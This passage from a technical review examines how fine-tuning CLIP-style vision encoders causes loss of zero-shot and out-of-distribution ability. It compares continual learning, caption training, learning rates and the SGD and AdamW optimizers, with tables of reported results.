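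The rank correlation of 0.96 overstates CKA's practical usefulness because the 48 runs include very gentle and very destructive settings, which are easy to put in order. Within a single dataset and method, the correlation averaged 0.79. When Xia used CKA to choose among the EuroSAT runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, the chosen run had 50.1% retention, compared with an average of 41.2% for a random choice. Choosing by a simpler measure, the change in the angle of the final image embeddings, gave 56.9%. The data are too few to show that CKA is better than the simpler measure.

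CKA values from different tasks aren't fully comparable either. Full fine-tuning on traffic signs gave a higher CKA than full fine-tuning on pets (0.71 against 0.68), but only a third of the CIFAR-100 retention. The distance the weights moved predicts retention less well than CKA does. Training only the last block at the highest learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at the second-highest rate, yet it retained 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for full fine-tuning.

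All of this evidence is correlational and comes from one model family, small training sets and six epochs of training. Xia found that moving the weights partway back to their pretrained values restores retention, but that doesn't identify which of the network's many changes caused the loss.

### More training and many tasks in a row

A low learning rate doesn't prevent forgetting if training goes on for long enough. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Stop Learning*, fine-tuned the same CLIP architecture on about 600,000 cropped photographs of 80 everyday objects from the COCO dataset. Their initial learning rate was 0.000001, a third of Xia's lowest. But 15 epochs at 100 images per step comes to about 90,000 steps, compared with 300 in Xia's EuroSAT runs. They then tested zero-shot accuracy on 351 ImageNet classes:

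| Part trained | Accuracy on the 80 objects (%) | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 62.6 |
| Both encoders | 74.2 | 44.2 |
| Image encoder only | 74.1 | 38.8 |
| Text encoder only | 64.9 | 56.4 |

Training only the image encoder reduced performance on other tasks the most. Training both encoders reduced it somewhat less for the same gain on the new task. Ding and colleagues suggest that when both can adapt, neither has to change as much. Training only the text encoder taught the model less about the new task but harmed performance on other tasks the least, possibly, they write, because the training signal reaches only the words in the prompts and class names and so disturbs the rest of the vocabulary less.

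They also tested whether the model could match photographs with full captions. They used COCO images, whose captions mention the same 80 objects, because they expected better recognition of those objects to help. But when they trained both encoders, the share of photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption first fell from 69.3% to 32.5%. Training the model to name cropped objects evidently made it worse at recognising descriptions of the scenes around them.

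In a second experiment, the model learned the objects in eight groups of ten, one group after another. With both encoders trained, zero-shot accuracy ended at 50.0%, higher than when the model learned all 80 objects at once. But training in stages took only about two thirds as many steps, so the comparison doesn't show that this approach does less harm to zero-shot accuracy. By the end, accuracy on the earlier groups had also fallen by an average of 18 points from its level just after the model trained on them.

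Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on a much more varied sequence of 11 datasets, with 1,000 steps on each, and tested it on all 11 after every stage. When the datasets were in alphabetical order, from aircraft to the scene dataset SUN397, the model averaged 44.6% accuracy on those it had not yet reached, against 69.4% for the original CLIP. In a second, random order, it averaged 46.6% against 65.4%. Their own method, which trains the model to keep matching the original CLIP's outputs on unrelated images, kept the average for the alphabetical order at 68.1%.

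The results for individual datasets, here from the alphabetical sequence, are more telling than the averages:

| Dataset (place in sequence) | Original CLIP (%) | Average before its turn (%) | After all 11 tasks (%) | Tuned on it alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (1st) | 24.3 | – | 31.0 | 62.0 |
| Caltech101 (2nd) | 88.4 | 67.1 | 89.3 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (3rd) | 68.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 89.6 |
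| Flowers (6th) | 71.0 | 35.0 | 71.1 | 97.5 |
| Food-101 (7th) | 88.5 | 57.7 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| Stanford Cars (10th) | 64.7 | 20.5 | 77.3 | 89.6 |

Caltech101 contains pictures of common objects and was the second dataset the model trained on, so the 67.1% is its accuracy after training on aircraft alone. A thousand steps on one narrow task lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by over 21 points. The loss doesn't obviously keep growing with every new task. Averaged over the stages before their own training, most of the datasets kept between 65% and 76% of their original accuracy, including SUN397, which came last. This is only a rough indication, because the averages cover different numbers of stages and the datasets differ in difficulty.

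By the end of the sequence, the model was worse than the original CLIP on Food-101 and CIFAR-100, even though it had trained on both. It was no better than the original on flowers.

### Training on captions

All of these experiments trained on class labels. CLIP learned its breadth from captions, so fine-tuning on more captions might preserve it. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) include a useful test of this in *CLIP-FMoE*, as the baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 with a contrastive loss on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. Each image came with its original caption and typically four sentences that a multimodal language model had written about it. They trained only some of the layers, which hold about 15% of the weights.

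Average zero-shot accuracy over 11 datasets still fell from 69.6% to 66.1%. The biggest losses were on flowers (79.2% to 69.6%) and cars (77.9% to 69.1%), and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Accuracy rose on scenes in SUN397 (67.6% to 71.2%) and on EuroSAT (62.6% to 65.2%). The average score for matching images with captions, the skill this training targets most directly, rose from 74.0% to 81.6%.

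The pattern seems to come from a change in the captions' vocabulary. Classifying car models and flower species requires their names, which web captions often include, while a generated description is more likely to mention a red car on a street. Tran and colleagues similarly distinguish generated captions from the keyword knowledge that CLIP picked up from the internet, but they did not test whether this difference causes the pattern. One test would be to train on the original captions alone and compare the drops in performance on cars and flowers.

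Fine-tuning with the pretraining loss is therefore not enough to preserve a model's performance on other tasks. In Mukhoti and colleagues' benchmark, the method that used the contrastive loss had the worst average of the six. Tran and colleagues found much smaller drops in performance than most of Xia's, but their model was larger, their images were more varied and most of the model's weights were frozen, so the captions may not explain the difference.

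### Vision encoders inside larger models

Image encoders like CLIP's now often process the visual input to larger systems. A multimodal language model converts the encoder's output into a form that its language model can process alongside text, and robot policies often build on such models. Fine-tuning the whole system can change the encoder too.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, trained the LLaVA-OneVision model on five skills in turn, including counting, naming birds and reading clocks. They tracked its average score on eight general benchmarks, which started at 76.4. The gains in this table are average improvements on each skill just after training on it:

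| Part trained | Gain on the new skills (points) | Change on general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Language model only | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Vision encoder only | +9.6 | −10.8 |

Most of the forgetting came with changes to the language model, but training the encoder had the worst trade-off, since the model lost more than it gained. The result varies between models. When Zhu and colleagues trained the encoder and the small module that connects it to the language model, LLaVA-NeXT gained 0.1 points and lost 13.4, while Qwen2.5-VL gained 12.1 and lost 6.2.

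Those scores measure the whole system, so we can't tell from them how the features changed. In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) detached the encoders after training and fitted linear probes for ImageNet. Encoders from models trained to prefer good answers over bad ones scored nearly 2 points higher than encoders from models trained only to imitate good answers. More data improved the encoder only with preference training. The training objective therefore affects the features even when it applies only to text, but these results don't show how either fine-tuned encoder compares with the original.

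In *Predictive Regularization Against Visual Representation Degradation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied probes to image features as they passed through the language model. The probes were less accurate in its middle layers than at its input, and this gap grew during training while the model improved at answering questions about images. The model similarly loses general visual information as it improves at one kind of output, but the loss occurs after the encoder.

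*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, a robot policy that turns images and instructions into arm movements, before and after fine-tuning it on 1,400 demonstrations. Probe accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 79.9% to 77.5%. The loss is small, but OpenVLA had already trained on a large amount of robot data, which may have lowered its accuracy before the first measurement.

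Kachaev and colleagues also compared OpenVLA with the vision-language model it came from. OpenVLA had to control a robot to put a carrot on the board that showed a named sign or symbol, while the original model only had to say where that board was. OpenVLA succeeded 29% of the time with traffic signs and 32% with weather symbols, compared with 48% and 62% for the original model. Both models scored 69% when the instruction named a colour, so difficulty moving the carrot is unlikely to explain the other gaps. Because colours matter in robot training data but weather symbols don't, the researchers think OpenVLA lost what its new training didn't require.

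Freezing the encoder would prevent any such loss in it, but this seems to work badly for robots. In Kachaev and colleagues' tests, a policy with a frozen encoder succeeded in at most 5% of attempts at any task, while one with ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in between 23% and 81%. *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports a similar but less extreme result. Freezing the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL cut its score on a set of simulated robot tasks from 46.75 to 25.5. The pretrained features may not suit the scenes a robot sees. Keeping the encoder close to its pretrained weights seems to work better than either freezing it or tuning it freely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *MAPS*, while letting the language layers change more, and report improvements of up to 30% on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

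## Whether the lost ability is erased or only harder to reach

A fine-tuned CLIP model can get worse at naming dog breeds because its features no longer separate the breeds, or because the features no longer align with the text vectors. If the candidate labels also include the new classes, the scores of those classes may have grown so high that they always exceed the breeds' scores. These explanations can be called erasure, misalignment and swamping.

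### Three ways to get the same photograph wrong

Suppose a model has been fine-tuned on satellite images and then chooses between three classes: beagle, basset hound and river. The table gives invented scores for one photograph of each breed, in the order beagle / basset / river:

| | Beagle photograph | Basset photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28 / 25 / 20 | 25 / 28 / 20 |
| Swamping | 24 / 21 / 27 | 21 / 24 / 27 |
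| Misalignment | 24 / 27 / 20 | 21 / 28 / 20 |
| Erasure | 26 / 27 / 20 | 26 / 27 / 20 |

With swamping, the model labels both dogs as a river, but it still scores the correct breed above the other. Adding 5 to both breed scores corrects both labels, and river photographs keep their correct label as long as their river score is more than 5 above both breed scores.

With misalignment, the model labels both dogs as bassets, and adding the same number to both breeds' scores does not change this. But the basset score is higher than the other breed's by 3 on one photograph and by 7 on the other, so a new head could separate the two photographs. No head can separate them after erasure, because their features are the same. Accuracy on the two photographs is 50% in both cases, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell misalignment from erasure.

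Swamping can lower accuracy on old classes only when a model has to choose among old and new classes together. Xia tested satellite-tuned CLIP models on CIFAR-100 with only the hundred CIFAR-100 classes as candidates, so high scores for satellite classes such as rivers and highways cannot explain the lost accuracy.

### Adding a constant to the scores

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took a classifier that already covered all the classes of a dataset, fine-tuned it on images of about half of those classes, usually in a new style, and tested it on all of them. For example, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs was fine-tuned on sketches of 500 classes and tested on sketches of all 1,000. The "absent" classes are those without fine-tuning images.

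They did the same with ImageNet-R and with Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. They also used eight datasets from VTAB, a collection of varied image tasks, with a CLIP ViT-B/32 whose head started from text vectors. In each case, they trained the encoder and the head together. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the trained classes and on the absent ones, with all classes as candidates:

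| Model | ImageNet-R and Sketch | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.5 / 23.8 | 59.3 / 57.4 | 61.8 / 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 / 3.5 | 86.4 / 39.1 | 88.3 / 22.4 |
| With a constant from the score gap | 80.3 / 30.5 | 85.3 / 48.2 | 87.7 / 44.9 |
| With a constant from a trial run | 60.1 / 54.0 | 47.1 / 67.8 | 82.3 / 63.1 |
| With a constant chosen on test images | 73.6 / 47.6 | 75.6 / 62.8 | 79.1 / 66.9 |
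| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 / 69.8 | 79.8 / 81.3 | 81.2 / 82.9 |

On the two ImageNet sets, fine-tuning cut accuracy on the absent classes from 23.8% to 3.5%. Adding one constant to the scores of all absent classes raised it to 47.6%, twice the pretrained level, but lowered accuracy on the trained classes by about 8 points. On VTAB and Office-Home, the best constant also raised accuracy on the absent classes slightly above the pretrained level.

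Choosing that best constant requires labelled test images of the absent classes, which are not available in practice. Mai and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first is the average gap, on the fine-tuning images, between the model's scores for wrong trained classes and its scores for absent ones. This helped everywhere but recovered only part of the loss on VTAB and Office-Home. For the second, they fine-tuned on some of the available classes, treated the rest as absent, and picked the constant that balanced the two groups. This worked well on Office-Home but the constant was too large on VTAB, where overall accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 62.8% with no constant.

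### What happened to the features

Adding a constant to the scores of classes absent from fine-tuning can help only if the model still ranks those classes correctly among themselves. Mai and colleagues tested this by removing the trained classes from the candidates. On ImageNet Sketch, fine-tuning lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on absent classes from 23.4% to 5.3% when all classes were candidates, but raised it from 29.6% to 55.2% when only the absent classes were. Fine-tuning on sketches of some objects had therefore made the model much better at telling apart sketches of others.

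They also tested the features without the head. For each class, they averaged the features of some labelled images and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Accuracy among the absent classes rose from 40.3% to 61.9% on the ImageNet sets, from 83.7% to 87.2% on VTAB and from 80.1% to 81.5% on Office-Home.

The ranking survives because training affects the absent classes almost equally. No fine-tuning image belongs to any of them, so each step lowers all their scores and moves their head weights in nearly the same direction. Meanwhile, the trained classes' weight vectors grow longer. Rescaling all the weight vectors to equal length raised absent-class accuracy only from 3.5% to 3.8% on the ImageNet sets and from 22.4% to 29.8% on Office-Home, so the angles between weights and features must also favour the trained classes.

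Mai and colleagues tentatively explain the better features using the same update rule as Kumar and colleagues' linear theory, in which training on an image also changes the features of images that resemble it. Training on a sketch of a dog therefore moves the features of a similar sketch of a cat in the same direction, which helps if both need the same correction for being sketches. In the linear theory, the pretrained features are already right, so such movement can only do damage.

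### Where a constant does not help

The absent classes in these experiments came from the same kind of images as the trained ones. Mai and colleagues did not test whether a model tuned on sketches still recognises photographs, or whether one tuned on satellite images still recognises pets. There is less reason to expect a shared correction in such cases. Even within one dataset, the benefit shrank when the trained classes were few or closely related, such as all dogs, and with some optimizers it depended on suitable settings.

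Fine-tuning did not always improve the features. With CLIP, accuracy on absent classes in the nearest-average test fell from 92.1% to 88.5% on Flowers102 and from 72.0% to 70.8% on the scenes of SUN397. These losses are small, but adding a constant to the absent classes' scores cannot reverse them.

The clearest failure was on iWildCam, a set of photographs from automatic animal cameras. The fine-tuning images came from a camera's first weeks or months, and the test images came from later. Accuracy on species absent from the fine-tuning images fell from 25.9% to 0.6%. It still fell from 33.9% to 27.3% when only those species were candidates, so swamping by the fine-tuned species was not the whole problem. Accuracy on the nearest-average test barely changed, from 32.0% to 31.8%. That looks more like misalignment between the head and the features than erasure, although the test is less sensitive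 when the features are this weak to begin with.

On Office-Home, ordinary fine-tuning raised the nearest-average accuracy for absent classes from 73.7% to 75.8%, but fine-tuning with a frozen head lowered it to 69.5%. Mai and colleagues suspect that training has to lower the absent classes' scores somehow, and that when the head is frozen, it can do so only by changing the features. People often fine-tune CLIP with a frozen text head, but if that head contains only the new classes, there are no absent-class scores to lower. The risk therefore applies mainly when the loss includes all the classes.

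### When images and text drift apart

Even before fine-tuning, a text head can classify poorly when the features are good. In Mai and colleagues' EuroSAT experiment, the original CLIP chose correctly among the five absent satellite classes 32.9% of the time. The nearest-average test reached 77.9% on the same images, with all ten classes as candidates. The classes were well separated in the features, but the text embeddings of the class names were poorly aligned with them. Similarly, in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), pretraining with a text encoder above a certain size lowered zero-shot accuracy but not linear-probe accuracy.

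Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tracked how well images and text matched throughout fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six pretrained image-text encoders, two each from the DFN, MetaCLIP and OpenAI CLIP families, on ImageNet or on one of two bird datasets.

The test used two kinds of caption. One names the class, as in "a photo of a Kentucky Warbler". The other begins "a bird with" and lists visible attributes instead of the name, such as olive-green upperparts, bright yellow underparts and a black crown. For each image, the model has to pick the right caption from those of all the classes. Captions with both would not have tested the attributes, because the models could rely on the name. In one set of models, swapping in another bird's name cut accuracy by 73 to 91 points, while swapping in another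 bird's attributes cut it by only about 1 to 11.

Their most detailed example is the largest DFN encoder, fine-tuned on 200 bird species. They trained it with captions in which the text encoder processed the attributes separately from the name, and they randomly left the name out of the final text vector half the time. The test on other birds uses 348 classes from the second dataset that do not occur in the first. All figures are percentages:

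| Test | Pretrained | Epoch 20 | Epoch 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, trained species | 88.8 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Attributes, trained species | 34.4 | 45.6 | 46.3 |
| Names, other birds | 83.0 | 76.1 | 70.8 |
| Attributes, other birds | 13.9 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Images only, other birds | 90.9 | 90.6 | 88.4 |

Someone choosing a checkpoint by accuracy on the names of the trained species would pick epoch 60. Between epochs 20 and 60, that accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, while the model lost most of what it had gained in matching other birds to their attributes. Comparing the pretrained model with the final one would show a small gain in attribute matching, but not the larger gain at epoch 20, when attribute matching was at its best. By that epoch, the model was already 7 points worse at naming other birds.

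The last row shows a test without text, in which Onda and colleagues assigned each image to the class whose other images had the nearest average embedding. Accuracy on this test fell by 2.5 points over the whole run, compared with 12 points when images were matched to class names. Most of the loss in naming other birds therefore looks like misalignment between images and text, though the images also became slightly less separable late in training.

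The match weakened because the images' similarity to a wrong caption rose more than their similarity to the correct one. From epoch 20 to epoch 60, the average cosine similarity between an image and its correct attribute caption rose by 0.0044, while the similarity to the wrong caption that had been closest at epoch 20 rose by 0.0080.

Onda and colleagues also combined encoders from different epochs. With the image encoder from epoch 60 and the text encoder from epoch 20, attribute accuracy on other birds was 15.2%. With the reverse combination, it was 17.1%, so the image encoder caused most of the decline in this run. The same swap in three other runs gave mixed results, and the margins of error were mostly too wide to tell which encoder caused more of the decline.

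### How much rests on one run

The rise and fall in the table, the image-only test and the similarity measurements all come from one encoder trained once on one dataset. Onda and colleagues ran the image-only test on a second model with a frozen text encoder and got a similar result, a fall from 91.2% to 88.0% late in training. Attribute accuracy on other birds also fell in that model, but similarity to the closest wrong attribute caption did not clearly rise relative to similarity to the correct one. The pattern in the similarities is therefore not a general sign of this kind of loss.

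The evidence on timing is broader. Onda and colleagues fine-tuned all six encoders on ImageNet with four kinds of caption and tested them on three datasets of birds and butterflies. Attribute accuracy peaked before the selected checkpoint in 65 of 72 cases, compared with 11 of 24 on ImageNet. However, random fluctuation alone could produce a count close to 65. The selected checkpoint was always the last of 11, and a curve that fluctuated around a constant level would peak before the last checkpoint about ten times in eleven.

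The size of the declines is better evidence. In 54 of the 65 cases, accuracy fell more than 0.5 points from its peak, while repeated tests of the same ImageNet checkpoint differ by only about 0.18 points. The declines are common but usually small, with a median of 1.35 points. However, each case is a single training run, and the six encoders are different models, so they don't count as repetitions of one experiment.

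### What the linear probes add

Mukhoti and colleagues found that probe accuracy on other tasks fell after fine-tuning. Neither misalignment with text nor swamping can explain this, because a new probe replaces the text head and its classes are only those of the task being tested. So some information in those models became harder for a linear head to use.

A small fall in probe accuracy can still be a serious loss. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) applies the measure used by Mukhoti and colleagues to networks that learn one task after another. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) reports that this work found much milder forgetting in the features than in the network's answers, but that Hess and colleagues later found even this mild forgetting to be harmful.

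*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats one of Hess and colleagues' experiments, in which a ResNet-18 learns CIFAR-100 in stages. Probe accuracy on the fifth group of classes quickly dropped back to its level before the network trained on that group. The probe still worked to some extent, but no better than if the network had never learned those classes.

This suggests a baseline that the CLIP experiments lack. Suppose probe accuracy on dog breeds falls from 93% to 88% after fine-tuning. If an encoder pretrained without any dogs would reach 83%, that five-point drop is half of what the dog pictures contributed. Without such an encoder, nobody can tell how much of a fine-tuned CLIP's probe accuracy comes from surviving knowledge of dogs and how much from general features such as shape and texture. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites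 a similar caution from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe does not by itself prove that knowledge of the task remains.

When the accuracy of a linear probe falls after fine-tuning, the information may still survive in an earlier layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot decode, so "less linearly separable" is a safer description than "erased".

### A test for a given model

Someone with a fine-tuned model and some labelled images of the lost task can tell the explanations apart with two measurements, each made on both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model:

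| Measurement | Swamping | Misalignment | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with only the lost classes as candidates | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Accuracy of a new linear head on frozen features | Unchanged | Unchanged | Falls |

Real models will often show both erasure and misalignment. Changes in probe accuracy and zero-shot accuracy are not directly comparable, because a new head fitted to labels usually starts from a higher accuracy than a text head and has less room to show damage. If probe accuracy falls by 3 points while zero-shot accuracy falls by 30, this suggests that misalignment is the larger problem, but it does not show that erasure accounts for exactly a tenth of the loss.

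A third measurement tests misalignment more directly. It uses unlabelled images of unrelated things to fit a linear map from the fine-tuned model's features back to the pretrained model's, then applies the original text head to the mapped features of the pets. If zero-shot accuracy returns, a single linear correction can undo the shift in the features. The fitting uses no pet images or breed labels, so the map cannot relearn the task as a new head could. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) applies a similar linear alignment to networks trained on a sequence of tasks and finds that it restores a substantial fraction of the information about visual concepts.

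Rotation of the features alone probably does not explain the loss in Xia's models, because centered kernel alignment is unaffected by rotations and still fell along with accuracy on CIFAR-100. A more general linear map might still undo much of the change. If averaging the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones recovered the ability, that would not show whether fine-tuning had erased it, because the average restores part of the original model along with whatever the fine-tuned one had kept.

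## Experiments on learning rates and optimizers

Every fine-tuned model in the earlier experiments required a choice of learning rate, number of epochs and optimizer, and these choices can matter a great deal. Xia's CLIP models fine-tuned on satellite images kept anywhere from less than 4% to 55% of their CIFAR-100 accuracy, depending on the learning rate alone. Other researchers have varied the same settings and measured accuracy on the new task or under distribution shift.

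### Learning rate and robustness

Wortsman and colleagues observed that small changes to ordinary settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, can alter accuracy under distribution shift a lot. They also observed that the best setting under shift can't be identified from accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

CLIP's ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned on ImageNet for ten epochs, with a classifier initialized from CLIP's text embeddings, and tested on the five standard shifted sets. Models trained at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets. The ImageNet difference would be hard to detect with 1,000 validation images, because the standard error of a single accuracy measurement would be about 1.2 points.

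Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy can also make robustness worse. Increasing it from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but lowered accuracy under distribution shift by 8 points.

At the usual settings, including a learning rate of 0.00003, the fine-tuned model averaged 53.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 58.1% for the original CLIP. If lowering the rate to 0.000003 really adds 8 points to that average, the result is about 62%. A tenfold change in learning rate could then determine whether fine-tuning on ImageNet appears to harm or improve OOD accuracy.

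This seems to conflict with the ten-shift comparison of probing and fine-tuning, where choosing the settings with OOD images raised fine-tuning's average by only 2 points. But for ImageNet, that comparison covered only three learning rates over a tenfold range, while the rates in Wortsman and colleagues' sweep span a range of at least 300-fold.

### The best learning rate for ImageNet

Even for accuracy on the new task, CLIP needs an unusually low learning rate. Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner*, started from a common recipe for fine-tuning on ImageNet, with a rate of 0.001, and changed one setting at a time. The first change was the learning rate:

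| Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 82.3 |
| 0.0005 | 82.3 |
| 0.0001 | 83.1 |
| 0.00005 | 83.8 |
| 0.00003 | 84.3 |
| 0.00002 | 84.3 |
| 0.00001 | 83.8 |

The best learning rates are 30 to 50 times lower than the default. Dong and colleagues then set each layer's rate to 60% of the rate of the layer above it, so the first of the 12 blocks in a ViT-B/16 learns at about 0.4% of the last block's rate. These layer-specific rates and a running average of the weights brought accuracy to 85.3%. Training for less time and no longer blending training images together raised it to 85.7%.

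They argue that the helpful changes all let the model adapt while changing its features as little as possible. This fits the theory that favours updating the encoder slowly, but they report accuracy only on ImageNet, so their experiments don't show whether the better recipe also does better on sketches or sculptures.

Wortsman and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because their model lost a lot of accuracy under shift at a rate of 0.00003, one of the two best in the table. The experiments differ, since Dong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a new head and larger batches. But a rate low enough for the best ImageNet accuracy may still be too high for the best OOD accuracy.

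### SGD and AdamW

The effect of a learning rate also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The two usual choices for vision models are stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and AdamW. For a weight θ with gradient g on the current batch, the updates are

SGD: θ ← θ − ηg

AdamW: θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares, called the second moment. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam is the older version, without the separate weight decay. SGD is often used with momentum, which replaces g with a running sum of recent gradients.

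If one weight has a gradient of 5 and another has a gradient of 0.05, SGD moves the first 100 times as far as the second. On AdamW's first step, after a standard correction for averages that start at zero, m equals g and √v equals the size of g. The ratio m/√v is therefore 1 or −1, and both weights move by η, apart from weight decay.

With AdamW, the learning rate is roughly the distance each weight moves per step, while SGD multiplies it by a gradient that may be large or small. The same rate can therefore produce different updates, so people normally use much lower rates with AdamW.

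AdamW also has to store m and v for every weight. SGD needs less memory, so it would be the better choice if it worked equally well.

### Large gradients in the first layer

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, tested whether it does. Ananya Kumar also led the work on feature distortion. They fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five datasets, each with an ID and an OOD test. Four have come up before: Living-17, DomainNet, satellite images and Camelyon's tissue samples. In the fifth, Waterbirds, the training images mostly show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land, but the OOD test removes that correlation.

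Every model started with a random head. The researchers tried six learning rates per optimizer, from 0.00003 to 0.01 for SGD with momentum and from 0.0000003 to 0.0001 for AdamW. They chose the rate and the stopping point by accuracy on ID validation images.

In distribution, SGD averaged 90.3% and AdamW 91.5%. Out of distribution, the averages over the five datasets were:

| Model | SGD (%) | AdamW (%) | SGD, first layer frozen (%) |
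|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 75.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 77.3 | 79.5 | 79.4 |
| BiT ResNet-50 | 73.1 | 73.6 | 74.4 |
| BiT ResNet-101 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| Mean | 72.0 | 76.0 | 76.7 |

AdamW's 4-point lead over SGD comes mostly from the two CLIP models, and on the other five it is only about one point. A good part of the gap on the CLIP models comes from DomainNet, where SGD's results are erratic. The smaller CLIP model trained with SGD scored 72.8% on the DomainNet photographs, with a margin of error of 18 points. Without DomainNet, AdamW still leads by about 6 points on the smaller CLIP model and 11 on the larger one.

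To find out why SGD did worse, Kumar, Shen and colleagues measured the gradients in each layer before any fine-tuning. In the transformers and ConvNeXt, the first layer had noticeably larger gradients than the other pretrained layers. This layer, called the embedding layer, turns small squares of pixels into vectors. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, its gradients were about five times as large as the others.

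SGD uses one learning rate for all layers, so a rate that suits the rest of the network changes the first layer too much, while a rate low enough for the first layer leaves the others undertrained. AdamW divides each update by the size of the gradients, so it largely avoids this problem.

If this explanation is right, freezing the first layer should help SGD a lot and AdamW very little. In a transformer, this layer holds less than 1% of the weights. In the ResNets and ConvNeXt, the researchers also froze the first stage. Freezing raised SGD's average OOD accuracy from 72.0% to 76.7%, but AdamW's only from 76.0% to 76.5%.

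A gentler alternative to freezing the first layer is to give it a learning rate five times lower than the rest. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, this raised average OOD accuracy from 67.9% to 75.0%, close to the 75.9% reached by freezing. Adding weight decay to SGD or removing its momentum made almost no difference, so neither weight decay nor momentum explains the gap between the optimizers.

SGD did best when the new images resembled the pretraining data. Living-17 comes from ImageNet, and on its OOD images a ConvNeXt scored 94.0% with SGD and 90.3% with AdamW. Large changes to the first layer may do less harm when the model is fine-tuned on familiar kinds of images.

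Freezing the first layer also reduces memory use. Fine-tuning the larger CLIP model took 7.1 GB with AdamW, but 4.8 GB using SGD without momentum and a frozen first layer. This last method used the least memory and had the highest OOD accuracy averaged over all seven models, at 76.9%.

### How the optimizer changes the case for probing first

For CLIP's ViT-B/16, Kumar, Shen and colleagues also tried linear probing and LP-FT. The table gives averages over the same five datasets:

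| Method | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 86.4 | 71.5 |
| Random head, SGD | 90.0 | 67.9 |
| Random head, AdamW | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| Random head, SGD, first layer frozen | 92.1 | 75.9 |
| Probed head, SGD | 91.2 | 75.0 |
| Probed head, AdamW | 92.2 | 75.7 |
| Probed head, SGD, first layer frozen | 92.1 | 77.5 |

Out of distribution, probing does better than full fine-tuning with SGD but much worse than full fine-tuning with AdamW. The choice of optimizer can therefore determine whether probing or fine-tuning does better on the same data. Probing's weak average comes mostly from Waterbirds and the satellite images. On Living-17, probing still beat fine-tuning with AdamW, 86.2% to 82.8%.

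LP-FT's advantage also depends on the optimizer. Starting from a probed head added 7 points with SGD but nothing with AdamW. The runs with a probed head also used learning rates ten times lower, so the SGD gain could come from the head, the lower rate or both. With AdamW, making both changes did not affect the average, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random head is the main cause of poor OOD accuracy, at least for this model and these five shifts.

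### Adam with very few images

Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the two optimizers in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, using much smaller training sets. They adapted CLIP to 11 datasets with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Many researchers avoid full fine-tuning in this setting because they expect it to overfit. Instead, they train small additions such as LoRA, or learn vectors that replace the wording of the captions, as CoOp does.

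Mrabah and colleagues trained both the image encoder and the text encoder, always for 30 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. For the ViT-B/32, which averages 60.2% on these datasets before any training, the results were:

| Images per class | Adam (%) | SGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 67.7 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 70.6 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 73.2 |
| 8 | 24.8 | 75.8 |
| 16 | 35.0 | 79.1 |

On the pets dataset, with 16 images per breed, SGD raised accuracy from 85.1% to 91.9% and Adam cut it to 25.2%. AdamW did about as badly as Adam with each of three weight-decay settings. Full fine-tuning with SGD also outperformed LoRA, CoOp and several other methods that train few weights, on all three CLIP models and for every number of images tested.

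These losses differ from those in the rest of the literature on fine-tuning CLIP because the models fine-tuned with Adam got worse even at the task they were training on.

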